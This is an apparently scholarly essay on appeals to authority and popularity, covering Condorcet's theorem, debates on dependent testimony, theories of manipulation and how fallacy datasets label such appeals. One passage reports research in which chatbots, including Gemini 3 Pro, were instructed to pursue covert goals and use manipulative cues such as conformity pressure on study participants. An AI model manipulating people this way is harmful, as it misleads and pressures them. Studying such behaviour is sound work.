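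| Bandwagon pressure | A speaker urges someone to believe or act because others do, whether or not those others have evidence | "The whole street has bought air conditioning. Do you want to be the only one who hasn't?" |

The same people can belong in different rows for different claims. The growers are an informed majority on when their grapes ripen. If they predict the summers of 2050, they are only a large group without relevant knowledge, unless they have studied the subject or are repeating what climatologists told them.

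Mere popularity can still be weak evidence. Many of the townspeople have probably heard a climatologist on the radio, so their opinion may repeat expert opinion at second or third hand. A reader who can consult the climatologists directly learns very little more from the townspeople.

Unlike the other three, bandwagon pressure is something a speaker does. It can accompany any sort of agreement, including a real expert consensus, so showing that the consensus exists doesn't show that the speaker used it fairly.

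Majority votes cause further confusion. "Most residents voted for more trees, so the council should plant them" appeals to the residents' right to decide, much as an official's order relies on the authority of the office. Van Laar points out that someone can accept such a decision as democratically legitimate and still think the policy is bad. The commenter would be using the vote as evidence of the policy's merits only if they had argued that trees will cool the streets because most residents think so.

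### What independent judgement adds

Condorcet, a French marquis of the eighteenth century, showed when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. Suppose that 101 judges answer the same yes-or-no question. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and no judge's answer depends on another's. The majority is right if at least 51 judges are, and the probability of that is the sum, for every *k* from 51 to 101, of

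C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*)

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. The sum is about 0.98. On average about 61 judges answer correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. For the majority to be wrong, the number of correct answers has to fall about two standard deviations below the average, which happens roughly one time in fifty.

If 100 of the judges copy the remaining one, the majority is right exactly when that judge is, which is 60 per cent of the time. Their vote will be 101 to 0, whereas independent judges would typically split about 61 to 40, so a reader who goes by the size of the majority will trust the wrong group. Unanimity on a hard question can be a reason to suspect copying.

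Copying makes a majority vote much less reliable well before everyone does it. In the table below, some of the 101 judges copy one leader's vote and the rest judge independently. Every judge, including the leader, is right 60 per cent of the time.

| Judges voting with the leader, including the leader | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
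| 31 | 61% |
| 51 or more | 60% |

When 31 of the 101 judges vote as a bloc behind one leader, the group loses nearly all the benefit of its size. The other 70 typically split about 42 to 28 in favor of the right answer, and that 14-vote lead is too small to outvote the bloc when its leader is wrong.

Dedrick (2019), in *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?*, uses Condorcet's theorem to argue that appealing to popularity is not in itself a fallacy. Particular appeals can then be tested against the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the question has only two possible answers. Arguing from "the best-selling van in America" to "the best van in America" fails this test, because buyers choose among many vans and the sales figures don't show how they would rank them.

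Another condition is competence, which means that the judges, taken together, are right more often than not. If each of the 101 were right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time. Dedrick thinks one should presume competence unless the question gives a reason not to. Dedrick's example of an exception is a survey of 26,492 people in 24 countries, in which 61 per cent said they believed in intelligent alien civilisations. It is unclear what evidence anyone could have used, so the result is no guide to whether the aliens exist.

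Dedrick accepts that opinion leaders reduce the number of people judging independently, but thinks a large group can still be a useful guide, especially if its leaders lean in different directions. How useful it is depends on how many leaders there are and how evenly followers are divided among them. If the 101 judges form eleven nearly equal blocs, each copying its own independent leader, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, the same as for eleven independent judges and a good deal better than for one.

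Judges can also lose their independence without copying anybody. If every climatologist relied on the same faulty temperature record, they would all tend to make the same mistake, however honestly each of them worked. The theorem requires that one judge's error not make another's more likely. Real experts rarely meet this condition completely, because they share textbooks, instruments and teachers. The 98 per cent figure therefore illustrates what independence can do and is not an estimate for any actual profession.

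### Whether followers count

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman considers a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree. He doubts that the layperson should rely on how many other experts take each side. He begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers make the guru's opinion popular without giving an outsider any further reason to accept it.

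The argument can be put in terms of the ratio that measures how strongly one source's word supports a claim. For a second person who agrees with the first, the relevant ratio is

P(second agrees, given that the first asserts A and A is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first asserts A and A is false)

A slavish follower agrees in both cases, so both probabilities are 1 and their ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, however many followers there are.

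Keller's forecast raised the listener's probability for worse heatwaves from 0.3 to 0.66. If a second climatologist, equally reliable and fully independent, makes the same forecast, the probability rises to 0.90. If an assistant who repeats whatever Keller says makes it, the probability stays at 0.66. If the forecast is backed by a colleague who would do so with probability 0.95 if it were right and 0.7 if it were wrong, the probability rises to 0.72. So Goldman's argument does not require complete independence. Another believer adds evidence as long as they are more likely to go along with a true claim than a false one.

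Goldman also treats credentials as a kind of agreement. A university awards a doctorate to people who have mastered the methods its examiners think fundamental and who accept what the examiners regard as basic facts. Someone who cites both Keller's doctorate and the support of Keller's former examiners may therefore count some judgements twice.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument, that non-independent believers add nothing, is not true in general. Coady holds that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. Coady also gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

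The principle can fail. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that Keller forecasts no better than an air-conditioning salesman. Keller's forecast then raises the listener's probability of worse heatwaves from 0.3 to only 0.42. The listener later learns that forty growers compared Keller's old forecasts with the summers that followed, and have repeated whatever Keller says ever since. None of them has judged the new forecast independently, but their trust is evidence about Keller because they based it on Keller's record. If it lowers the listener's doubt about Keller from 0.5 to 0.2, the probability of worse heatwaves rises to 0.53.

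That would not help if the forty-first grower trusted Keller only because the other forty did. Coady finds an important truth behind Goldman's principle in the economics of information cascades, where people decide in turn and can see earlier choices. Suppose each person has a private hint that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the first two people both follow their hints and answer yes. The third person should answer yes even if the third hint points to no, because two hints outweigh one. The third answer therefore reveals nothing about the third hint, and the fourth person is in the same position as the third. A line of 101 people can all answer yes on the strength of two hints without anyone behaving foolishly or slavishly, and they will be right about 69 per cent of the time.

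Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), objects that the guru's followers are a poor model of how people usually depend on each other. Someone who takes a colleague's word can still consider whether the colleague is reliable, watch for signs of error and drop the belief if any appear. Lackey argues that agreement from someone who depends on a source in this critical way does carry weight.

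These positions are closer than they look. Goldman is right about followers who would repeat anything, while Coady and Lackey are right that few real believers are like that. Climatologists who learned from the same textbooks are not independent in Condorcet's sense, but many of them would notice a serious mistake in a colleague's forecast, and some would want to publish it. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one opinion and weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. How much weaker is an empirical question about the field, and nobody can answer it from a sentence reporting the agreement.

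Van Laar has a different reservation, which would apply even if the judges were perfectly independent. A majority can indicate that a claim is true without explaining why, and it usually fails to address the other person's reasons for doubt. If someone thinks a new car park explains the rising temperatures at the local weather station, the number of climatologists who disagree does not show what is wrong with that explanation. Van Laar suggests that it is often sensible to respond to a headcount by looking at the question again before changing one's mind. This is good advice for people who have the time and ability to settle a question themselves. A radio listener deciding whether to insulate the attic usually has neither, so a real expert consensus is probably the best evidence available to them.

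### Five hard cases

Suppose that a meteorological society with 5,000 members publishes a consensus statement that the region's heatwaves will get worse. Its value as evidence depends on how the society arrived at it. Walton's list includes a subtype for this, which Jansen describes as accepting a decision because a group has deliberated about it intelligently and extensively. If twelve specialists spent a year going through the measurements, the statement is strong evidence. Condorcet's arithmetic does not apply to them, because they talked to each other and so did not judge independently, but discussion can correct mistakes as well as spread them. If the board approved a press officer's draft in an afternoon, the statement adds little. In either case, the society's other members count as further judges only if somebody asked them. The full statement may well list its authors and describe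 their procedure, but someone who comments only that "the meteorological society agrees" leaves this out.

A comment might cite a petition to claim that "five hundred scientists reject the forecast." Whether that shows expert disagreement depends first on what the signatories study. If most are engineers, chemists and physicians, the appeal fails the field question from the expert scheme, and their number shows only that the view is popular among educated people. Even if all 500 were climatologists, a reader would need to know how many others had declined to sign, because a petition records only its supporters. A reader can check the signatories' fields if the petition lists them, but usually can't find out how many people declined, and can't learn either from the word "scientists" in a comment.

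The strength of the claim "Nine out of ten dentists recommend this toothpaste" depends most on what the dentists were asked. If they could recommend as many brands as they liked, nine out of ten might recommend every toothpaste in the shop. Dedrick examines a similar advertisement, in which more than 250,000 hairdressers "believe in" a hair colouring, and asks what they think of other products and whether the company has given them incentives. Payment from the manufacturer would also mean that the experts' opinions were not independent, because it would push them all towards the same answer. The slogan has the right kind of expert and a precise proportion, so it looks better than most appeals to consensus, but the question, the selection of dentists and any payments would appear only in the small print, if at all.

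For much of the twentieth century, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, research showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes many of them. A patient who cited the medical consensus in 1970 had a reasonable argument for a false conclusion, but the same argument is bad today because the experts have changed their minds. To judge the appeal, a reader needs to know what the experts believed when the speaker cited them, and on what evidence. A date on the text helps, but the reader still has to know the history of the field. Jansen notes that critics of popularity arguments like to cite the long-held belief that the Earth was flat. Such examples prove that widespread agreement can be wrong, but all defeasible evidence can mislead. Even the majority of Condorcet's 101 independent judges is wrong about one time in fifty.

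A comment can report a consensus accurately and still shame a doubter. Someone asks why climatologists expect worse heatwaves, and a commenter replies, "Practically every climatologist on Earth accepts this. Only an idiot would need to ask." If the claim about climatologists is true, it is good evidence however rudely the commenter presents it. The insult is bandwagon pressure. Walton and Macagno quote Aristotle's complaint about speech-writers who say "Who does not know this?" so that listeners, ashamed of their ignorance, will agree. Van Laar considers such intimidation one of the ways an argument from popularity becomes fallacious, because it makes the other person afraid of seeming abnormal or difficult.

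This last case depends on whether the commenter leaves room for the question, which the text does show. A reader can see the insult without knowing any climatology, though checking the consensus takes outside knowledge. An annotator who can give the reply only one label must choose between recording the sound evidence and recording the pressure. If the annotator chooses "fallacious", a program that discards everything with that label will also discard a true report of what climatologists think.

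## When an appeal to authority is manipulative

Walton's critical questions help a reader judge whether an appeal to authority is sound. No comparable checklist exists for judging whether the person making the appeal is manipulating someone, as the commenter who called a doubter an idiot may have been. Philosophers disagree even about what counts as manipulation.

### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

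*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

If manipulation has to bypass reason literally, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any appeal to authority is manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more usable definition of manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. An advertisement in which an actor in a white coat recommends an air conditioner might qualify, because some viewers will trust the recommendation more without noticing that the coat is the reason. But the definition excludes open peer pressure, such as asking someone whether they want to be the only one on the street without air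 conditioning, even though peer pressure is a standard example of manipulation. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad. It would include dressing up for an interview, and a climatologist who wore a suit on television would be manipulating the viewers.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) includes any attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A commenter who knowingly calls a talk-show host "a leading climate scientist" fits both descriptions, and so does one who writes "everyone has already switched" after checking only three houses. Because Noggle's version includes emotions, it also covers making someone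 more ashamed of a question than is warranted. It has trouble classifying a true warning that the neighbours will disapprove as manipulation, since the warning creates no false belief.

The pressure account handles that warning easily. Its best-known example is an appeal to authority, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. A physician makes it clear to his patient that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She still isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but agrees to take it to stay on good terms with him. Faden and her co-authors place this between rational persuasion and coercion. The physician may well be right about the drug, and the patient may have excellent reasons to trust him, but those reasons are not why she agrees.

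Most writers who discuss pressure think that it is only one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The objection to such definitions is that they don't explain what the two forms have in common. Noggle now answers that both induce mistakes, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and sees a continuum without a clear boundary. For sorting comments, an either-or definition is good enough, with manipulation defined as influence that works by trickery or pressure instead of by giving good reasons. A comment can contain a good reason and still be manipulative if the pressure would have the same effect without that reason.

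### Four combinations

Soundness and manipulation vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Honest | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | "Anna Keller, a climatologist at the university, expects worse heatwaves. The interview is on the station's website." Keller did say so, and the commenter believes her. | A resident asks how certain the forecast is for the coast. A commenter replies, "Nearly every climatologist accepts it. Do you want pensioners to die?" The consensus is real. |
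| **Weak** | "Dr Marsh on the radio is a climate scientist, and he expects worse heatwaves." Marsh is a dentist with a talk show, but the commenter has confused him with someone else. | A commenter posts the same sentence about Marsh, knowing that he is a dentist. |

Whether the argument is sound depends on facts about the source. Anyone who looks up Marsh can see that the appeal to him fails, whatever the commenter's motives were.

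Whether the comment about Marsh is manipulative depends on what the commenter knew. The reply about the coast is manipulative even if its writer believes every word, because it makes asking shameful and leaves the resident without an answer. Walton treats this blocking of questions as central to the fallacy.

Some of this is visible in a single message. The wording of the reply about the coast shows pressure, although the same words could be a joke between friends. The two comments about Marsh are identical, so no program can tell them apart from the text alone. A program could use a search engine to find out that Marsh is a dentist, but not whether the commenter knew. A longer record helps more, because an honest error becomes less likely if another reader corrects the mistake and the commenter then posts the same sentence under the next article.

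Even the comment about Keller might not be honest. Suppose an air-conditioning salesman thinks climate forecasts are nonsense but quotes Keller's accurately to sell units. By Mills's standard he is manipulating his customers, because he gives them a reason he considers bad. Jason Hanna uses an objective standard, on which the reason has to be bad in fact. By that standard the customers have learned something true and have not been manipulated, even though the salesman doesn't believe what he told them.

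Accurate quotation can also mislead by omission. Keller may have said that heatwaves will get worse if emissions keep rising, and the commenter may leave out the condition. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of manipulation in conversations. GPT-based agents labeled its examples using source evidence, and the people who rechecked 100 samples had the same evidence. Someone with only the comment could not notice the missing condition.

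### Datasets that label manipulation

Several datasets of conversations include "manipulative" as a label. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". From film scripts, they took two-person dialogues that either contained stock phrases such as "you are too sensitive" or had been flagged by a classifier. Three students judged each dialogue, and 4,000 dialogues remained after a quality check. Agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Some annotators reported that long sessions made them see manipulation everywhere.

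The language models of the time flagged manipulation even more often. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 (35 per cent) of the 899 dialogues that all three students had judged harmless, and Llama-2-7B, a small open model, flagged 895. Wang and colleagues noticed that the models tended to misclassify swearing and general nastiness as manipulation. After fine-tuning, a larger Llama model reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on the dialogues with unanimous labels, but calling every dialogue in that test set manipulative would have scored 68 per cent. No model scored above a macro-F1 of 0.39 at naming the techniques.

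The eleven techniques include neither false authority nor appeal to popularity. "Shaming or belittlement" would probably cover the reply about the idiot. "Persuasion or seduction" includes using "logical reasoning to make others lower their defenses", so an annotator could apply that label to a sound citation of Keller. The definition also requires that the manipulator benefit, which would exclude someone who bullies an elderly neighbour, purely for the neighbour's good, into buying a fan. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) reuses this definition for 5,000 dialogues from web videos.

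Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIM*, labelled 1,063 courtroom conversations, some from the US Supreme Court and others from television shows such as *The People's Court*. Their eleven manipulation techniques include dismissal, defined as ignoring other people's questions to control information and choices, which is close to blocking critical questions. But they also include persuasion, defined as influence "through reasoning or appealing to their interests", so a lawyer who did nothing else would still be using a listed technique. On a sample of 100 conversations, agreement (kappa) was 0.68 on whether manipulation occurred and 0.59 on who the main manipulator was. Agreement on the techniques was only 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle several labels at once.

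Their system, also called CLAIM, tries to infer each speaker's intent before judging the conversation. It detected manipulation with 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for the same underlying model given only a few worked examples. About 62 per cent of the dataset is manipulative, so labelling everything manipulative would be nearly as accurate as the few-example method. In one sample output, the system lists a plaintiff's "intent" as her statement that she was never paid and is suing for the $3,375 she is owed. This restates her case but doesn't show whether she believes it, which must be known to apply the trickery account.

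Film dialogues between two people also leave out most bandwagon pressure, which usually needs a group. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) addresses this by using reality-show conversations among several people, though they may be performing for the cameras.

When the speaker is a chatbot, researchers don't have to guess at its intent, because they can write its instructions. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) told chatbots to manipulate, to persuade or just to help, and had people label the conversations. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a topic in policy, finance or health, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers always gave the model a covert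 goal, and in one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative cues. Their list of cues includes social conformity pressure, which is much the same as bandwagon pressure. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A detector that counts cues therefore measures attempts at manipulation and may poorly predict which ones succeed.

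Scoring the degree of manipulation hasn't removed the disagreement. For *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge both scored 1,680 dialogues. Some annotators' scores ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's were mostly between 20 and 40. After the researchers put the scores on a common scale, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.459, so either set accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. *CogManip* treats this as strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable, which seems overstated.

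### Whether a detector should consider intent

There are good reasons for a detector to ignore intent altogether. It is meant to assess arguments, and the appeal to Marsh is equally bad whether the commenter was lying or confused. Readers need to know that Marsh is a dentist, not what the commenter was thinking, and a program that guesses at intent will sometimes accuse honest people of lying.

This is right about arguments whose premises the reader can check, but when a reader has to take the commenter's word for something, the commenter's honesty affects the strength of the evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.3 for worse heatwaves and learns of Keller's forecast only from a comment. If the commenter would post it only if Keller had said it, the comment is as strong evidence as hearing her directly, and the probability rises to 0.66. If the commenter would post it whatever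 Keller had said, the probability stays at 0.3. A reader who thinks these equally likely should end up at about 0.40. Pressure such as "Do you want pensioners to die?" has no such effect, because it is not evidence about the weather.

The other reply is that the label names "propaganda" and "manipulation" imply a claim about the writer's motives, even if nobody has examined them. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 9,500 Telegram posts, 68 per cent of them labelled as containing manipulative narratives, with ten "manipulation techniques". According to *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), those labels are a variant of part of a scheme that earlier competitions used for "persuasion techniques". The change of name adds an accusation but no evidence about the people who wrote the posts.

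Philosophers disagree about how much intent the word "manipulation" implies. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want to get one's way and be reckless about the means, and that manipulators need not be aware of it. Michael Klenk thinks it is enough to disregard whether one's method shows people any reasons. Both standards require less than a plan to deceive, but they still concern the speaker's attitude. Both would apply to a commenter who repeats "everyone has switched" without caring whether it is true, and Klenk's may also apply to software that learns which messages work without regard to why.

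The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, is transparent, allows free and informed consent and complies with other laws. An emotional appeal that is open and accurate falls outside the ban, so a chatbot that shamed doubters by citing a real consensus would probably be legal in most cases. The legal test also depends on effects and harm, which are at least as hard to judge from a single message as intent is.

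Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether it is objectionable. A detector could follow this advice by reporting that a reply insults the person who asked, or that Marsh is a dentist, without using the word "manipulative". Readers could check both reports themselves. A moderator deciding whether to ban the commenter would still have to find out whether the mistake about Marsh was deliberate.

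## How fallacy datasets define the authority and popularity labels

Most detectors assign a label from a fixed list, so they cannot report that Marsh is a dentist. What the label "appeal to authority" covers depends on the instructions the annotators followed. The instructions for the best-known English datasets differ on whether it is a fallacy to accept Anna Keller's forecast because she is a climatologist.

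### Seven collections of arguments

Argotario is an online game that Ivan Habernal and colleagues released in 2017. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) describes how it produces labels. A player answers a question by deliberately committing one of five fallacies, and other players guess which one. The label becomes final once at least four of them agree with the writer. The game also has a "no fallacy" type.

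The propaganda corpus consists of news articles from 2017 to 2019, taken from 13 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check classes as propagandistic and 36 that it does not. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, used it for a competition in which 44 teams submitted systems. Six professional annotators marked the passages that used a propaganda technique and named the technique. Two of them read each article separately, then met a third person to settle their differences. Unmarked text counts as free of propaganda, but the part of the competition on naming techniques used only marked passages.

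In 2021, Saumya Sahai and colleagues built a corpus of Reddit comments. Helwe and colleagues explain that each crowd worker checked a comment for only one fallacy, so a comment in the non-fallacious class may contain a different one. In 2022, Pierpaolo Goffredo and colleagues labelled excerpts from US presidential debates, and Zhijing Jin and colleagues published LOGIC, a set of short examples from teaching websites such as study.com. LOGIC contains no sound arguments.

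Helwe and colleagues made *MAFALDA* by discarding the old labels on 200 texts from the Reddit, debate and LOGIC sets and labeling the texts again. The five of them discussed every fallacious passage, which took 130 person-hours. CoCoLoFa, which Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues released in 2024, is more like Argotario. Its 143 crowd workers wrote comments on news articles with help from a language model, and were told which fallacy, if any, to include.

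| Dataset | Size | Non-fallacious items | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 1,323 answers | Yes | At least four players agree with the writer |
| Propaganda corpus | 8,981 passages in 536 articles | Only the unmarked text | Gamma 0.26, or 0.60 after reconciliation |
| Reddit corpus | 8,576 texts | Yes, the great majority | Kappa 0.515, from 0.38 to 0.64 by fallacy |
| US debates | 1,557 excerpts | None among these excerpts | Alpha 0.46 to 0.60 |
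| LOGIC | 2,449 examples | None | Examples come from teaching sites |
| *MAFALDA* | 200 texts | 63 | Group discussion, with alternatives allowed |
| CoCoLoFa | 7,706 comments | Yes | Writers know the intended label |

Some of these sizes vary between papers. The Reddit figure is for the version included in *MAFALDA*. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with 2,050 comments, all of them fallacious. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) uses 841 comments, some of them non-fallacious. Scores that two papers report "on Reddit" can therefore come from different test data.

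The agreement figures also use different scales. Gamma measures whether annotators mark the same stretch of text as well as whether they give it the same label, so a high gamma is harder to reach than a high kappa. In the propaganda corpus, agreement rises from 0.26 to 0.60, but the two figures measure different things. The first compares annotators with each other before any discussion. Da San Martino and colleagues obtained the second by comparing each annotator with the final labels, which that annotator had helped to settle. The second figure is evidence that people could reach a joint decision, but much weaker evidence that a new pair of annotators would reach the same one.

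*MAFALDA* relabelled existing texts, and the new labels for a text overlapped with the old ones in 71.5 per cent of cases. This is a rough measure of agreement because some of the mismatches come from changes to the list of fallacies. Helwe and colleagues added types such as appeal to ridicule and dropped others that they found too vague.

### One sentence, several verdicts

A short version of the familiar comment is "The heatwaves here will get worse, because the climatologist Anna Keller says they will." In this example, Keller is a real climatologist and did say it.

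In Argotario, citing a climatologist about heatwaves is not a fallacy. Under the game's definition, citing authorities is not inherently fallacious but becomes so if the authority is irrelevant to the subject, and climatology is relevant to heatwaves.

The propaganda corpus defines an appeal to authority as treating a claim as true "simply because a valid authority or expert on the issue supports it", with no other evidence. The annotators' instructions give the example of someone who concludes that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, perhaps the foremost expert in the field, says that it is. They explain that Dawkins can be right, but his saying so does not make the claim true. The label also covers appeals to people with no expertise in the subject, such as citing the tennis player Serena Williams's praise of American foreign policy.

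The table applies each definition to the Keller sentence.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Argotario, "irrelevant authority" | No fallacy | Her field is relevant |
| Propaganda corpus, "appeal to authority" | Fallacy | The sentence gives no other evidence |
| US debates, "appeal to authority" | Fallacy | One subtype is an authority cited without evidence |
| LOGIC, "fallacy of credibility" | Fallacy | The label covers an appeal to any form of authority |
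| Reddit corpus and CoCoLoFa, if the label means false authority | No fallacy | She is a real authority |
| *MAFALDA*, description of the authority label | No fallacy | Her expertise is relevant and nobody has questioned it |
| *MAFALDA*, template for the same label | Fallacy | "E claims P", E seems to be an authority, "therefore, P" |
| *MAFALDA*, general definition of a fallacy | Fallacy | Her saying so does not entail it |

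The row for Reddit and CoCoLoFa is conditional because the label's name is not enough to determine the entry. Pan and colleagues call the Reddit class "appeal to false authority", and CoCoLoFa uses the same eight fallacy types.

LOGIC's definition is the broadest. Alhindi and colleagues reproduce it as "An appeal is made to some form of ethics, authority, or credibility", which does not mention any fault. This is harmless on a teaching site, where everything in the quiz is a fallacy and the student only has to name it. But a detector that applied this definition to ordinary comments would label every citation of a doctor as a fallacy.

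*MAFALDA* gives three different accounts of when an appeal to authority is fallacious. Its description of the label covers appeals to people whose expertise is irrelevant or questionable, and excludes appeals to a scientific consensus "when applicable". The accompanying template omits both conditions. If the example sentence said "nearly all climatologists" instead of "Anna Keller", the consensus exemption would exclude it from the authority label, but it would still be a fallacy under the general definition, which covers nearly all testimony.

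Helwe and colleagues seem to have applied the general definition loosely. Their guidelines discuss the argument that people should wear masks on public transport during a pandemic because otherwise they could get infected. The guidelines treat this argument as valid on the ground that the premise entails the conclusion. Strictly, it doesn't, because the argument also needs the premise that avoiding infection is worth the trouble of wearing a mask. Anyone willing to supply that premise could just as easily supply "climatologists are usually right about heat", and then the Keller sentence would count as valid too.

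The prompt in the *MAFALDA* experiments gave models the strict definition of a fallacy and a list of fallacy names, but left out the descriptions, which contain the exemption for consensus. A model that followed the prompt exactly would therefore have had to flag sound testimony as fallacious.

### Why the definitions differ

Da San Martino and colleagues chose only techniques that annotators could judge from the article alone. Annotators can usually see there whether a source offers other evidence, but often not whether the source is a real expert. This is probably part of the reason one label covers both Dawkins and Williams, although the literature on propaganda has a separate name, "testimonial", for people like Williams. The *MAFALDA* annotators could use Google and Wikipedia and spent an average of 12 minutes on each text, so they could apply a definition that depends on who the source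 is.

The broader definition also has some merit, because a newspaper reader may want to know when an article's only support for a claim is somebody's word, however eminent that person is. Under the instructions for the propaganda corpus, it is reasonable to defer to an authority in support of a claim unless the authority is the only justification. But nearly everyone who accepts a forecast or a diagnosis has no other justification. In Walton's account, people may assume that an expert has evidence until somebody asks for it, so relying on Dawkins is not yet a mistake.

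The Dawkins example moves straight from "Dawkins says so" to "it's true", which Walton would recognise as a fault. But the definition doesn't require this overconfidence, so it also covers a speaker who concludes only that evolution is probably true.

One published example shows how broad the label is. A monsignor who had served at the Vatican's embassy in Washington confirms that another churchman "said the truth". He may be lying or mistaken, but a lawyer would call him a witness because he is speaking about events near his own workplace. Under this definition, his statement is propaganda unless the article supports it with something else.

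Alhindi and colleagues used two further datasets, on Covid-19 and climate change, that follow a scheme by Elena Musi and colleagues. The scheme's "false authority" label covers sources who lack credibility or knowledge on the subject, as well as altered statements from real authorities. It is the only one of these definitions that explicitly includes misquotation, which Walton's opinion question addresses. Annotators need the expert's original statement to check for misquotation. Those working on the climate set had something close to this, because climate scientists had already reviewed the articles and commented on passages they thought misleading. Even so, two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.47, and an expert in fallacy theory made the final decisions.

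### What counts as an appeal to popularity

The popularity labels also vary. In LOGIC, *ad populum* means arguing that something is real or better because the majority thinks so. MAFALDA defines it almost the same way but covers actions as well as beliefs, and includes the reverse argument, that something is false because few people believe it. The propaganda corpus instead uses "bandwagon", which means urging people to join in because "everyone else is taking the same action".

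"Most people in town expect worse heatwaves, so they must be coming" fits the popularity definitions in LOGIC and *MAFALDA*, but not the bandwagon definition, because it contains no call to action. "The whole street has bought air conditioning, so you should too" fits the bandwagon and *MAFALDA* definitions. It fits the LOGIC definition only if buying something counts as thinking it better.

None of these definitions requires checking what the majority knows. The instructions for the propaganda corpus give "90% of citizens support our initiative. You should." as an example of bandwagon. This could be pressure to conform or a democratic reason to respect what citizens want. Another example only reports that 57 per cent of people would vote for Clinton.

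Expert consensus creates a problem in *MAFALDA* because the exemption appears only under the authority label. "Nearly all climatologists expect worse heatwaves, so they are probably coming" is exempt from that label but still matches the template for *ad populum*, in which many people believe something and the speaker concludes that it is true. An annotator with common sense would extend the exemption to this argument, but a program that applied the templates one by one would label it *ad populum*.

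In the debate corpus, popular opinion is a subtype of appeal to authority, so a candidate who says that most Americans agree gets the same main label as one who cites a general as an authority on the economy. In the Reddit corpus, appeals to authority and appeals to the majority are separate types. A detector that learned one corpus's labels perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on some examples from the other.

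Da San Martino and colleagues also merged bandwagon with *reductio ad hitlerum*, because each was rare. *Reductio ad hitlerum* means discrediting an idea by pointing out that hated people like it, as in "Do you know who else was doing that? Hitler!" They reasoned that both techniques appeal to what is popular or unpopular with some group. But the two share little wording, so a score for the merged class is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects bandwagon pressure alone.

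### Scores before 2025

The winning system in the 2020 competition had an F1 score of 0.64 over all 14 techniques, but 0.48 for appeals to authority and 0.08 for the merged bandwagon class. The best scores by any team were 0.51 for authority and 0.29 for bandwagon, and neither came from one of the top three systems. The organisers published these corrected scores after finding an error in their evaluation program.

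Alhindi and colleagues then trained T5, a language model from Google that answers in text, on five fallacy datasets together. Every test item was fallacious, so the model only had to name the type. The table shows the results for their larger version, with three billion parameters.

| Test set | F1 for authority | Authority items in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 0.77 | 29 |
| LOGIC | 0.70 | 33 |
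| Propaganda corpus | 0.49 | 17 |
| Climate | 0.27 | 10 |
| Covid-19 | 0.24 | 8 |

For *ad populum*, which only LOGIC had, F1 was 0.86 on 62 items. Bandwagon was too rare in the propaganda corpus to include.

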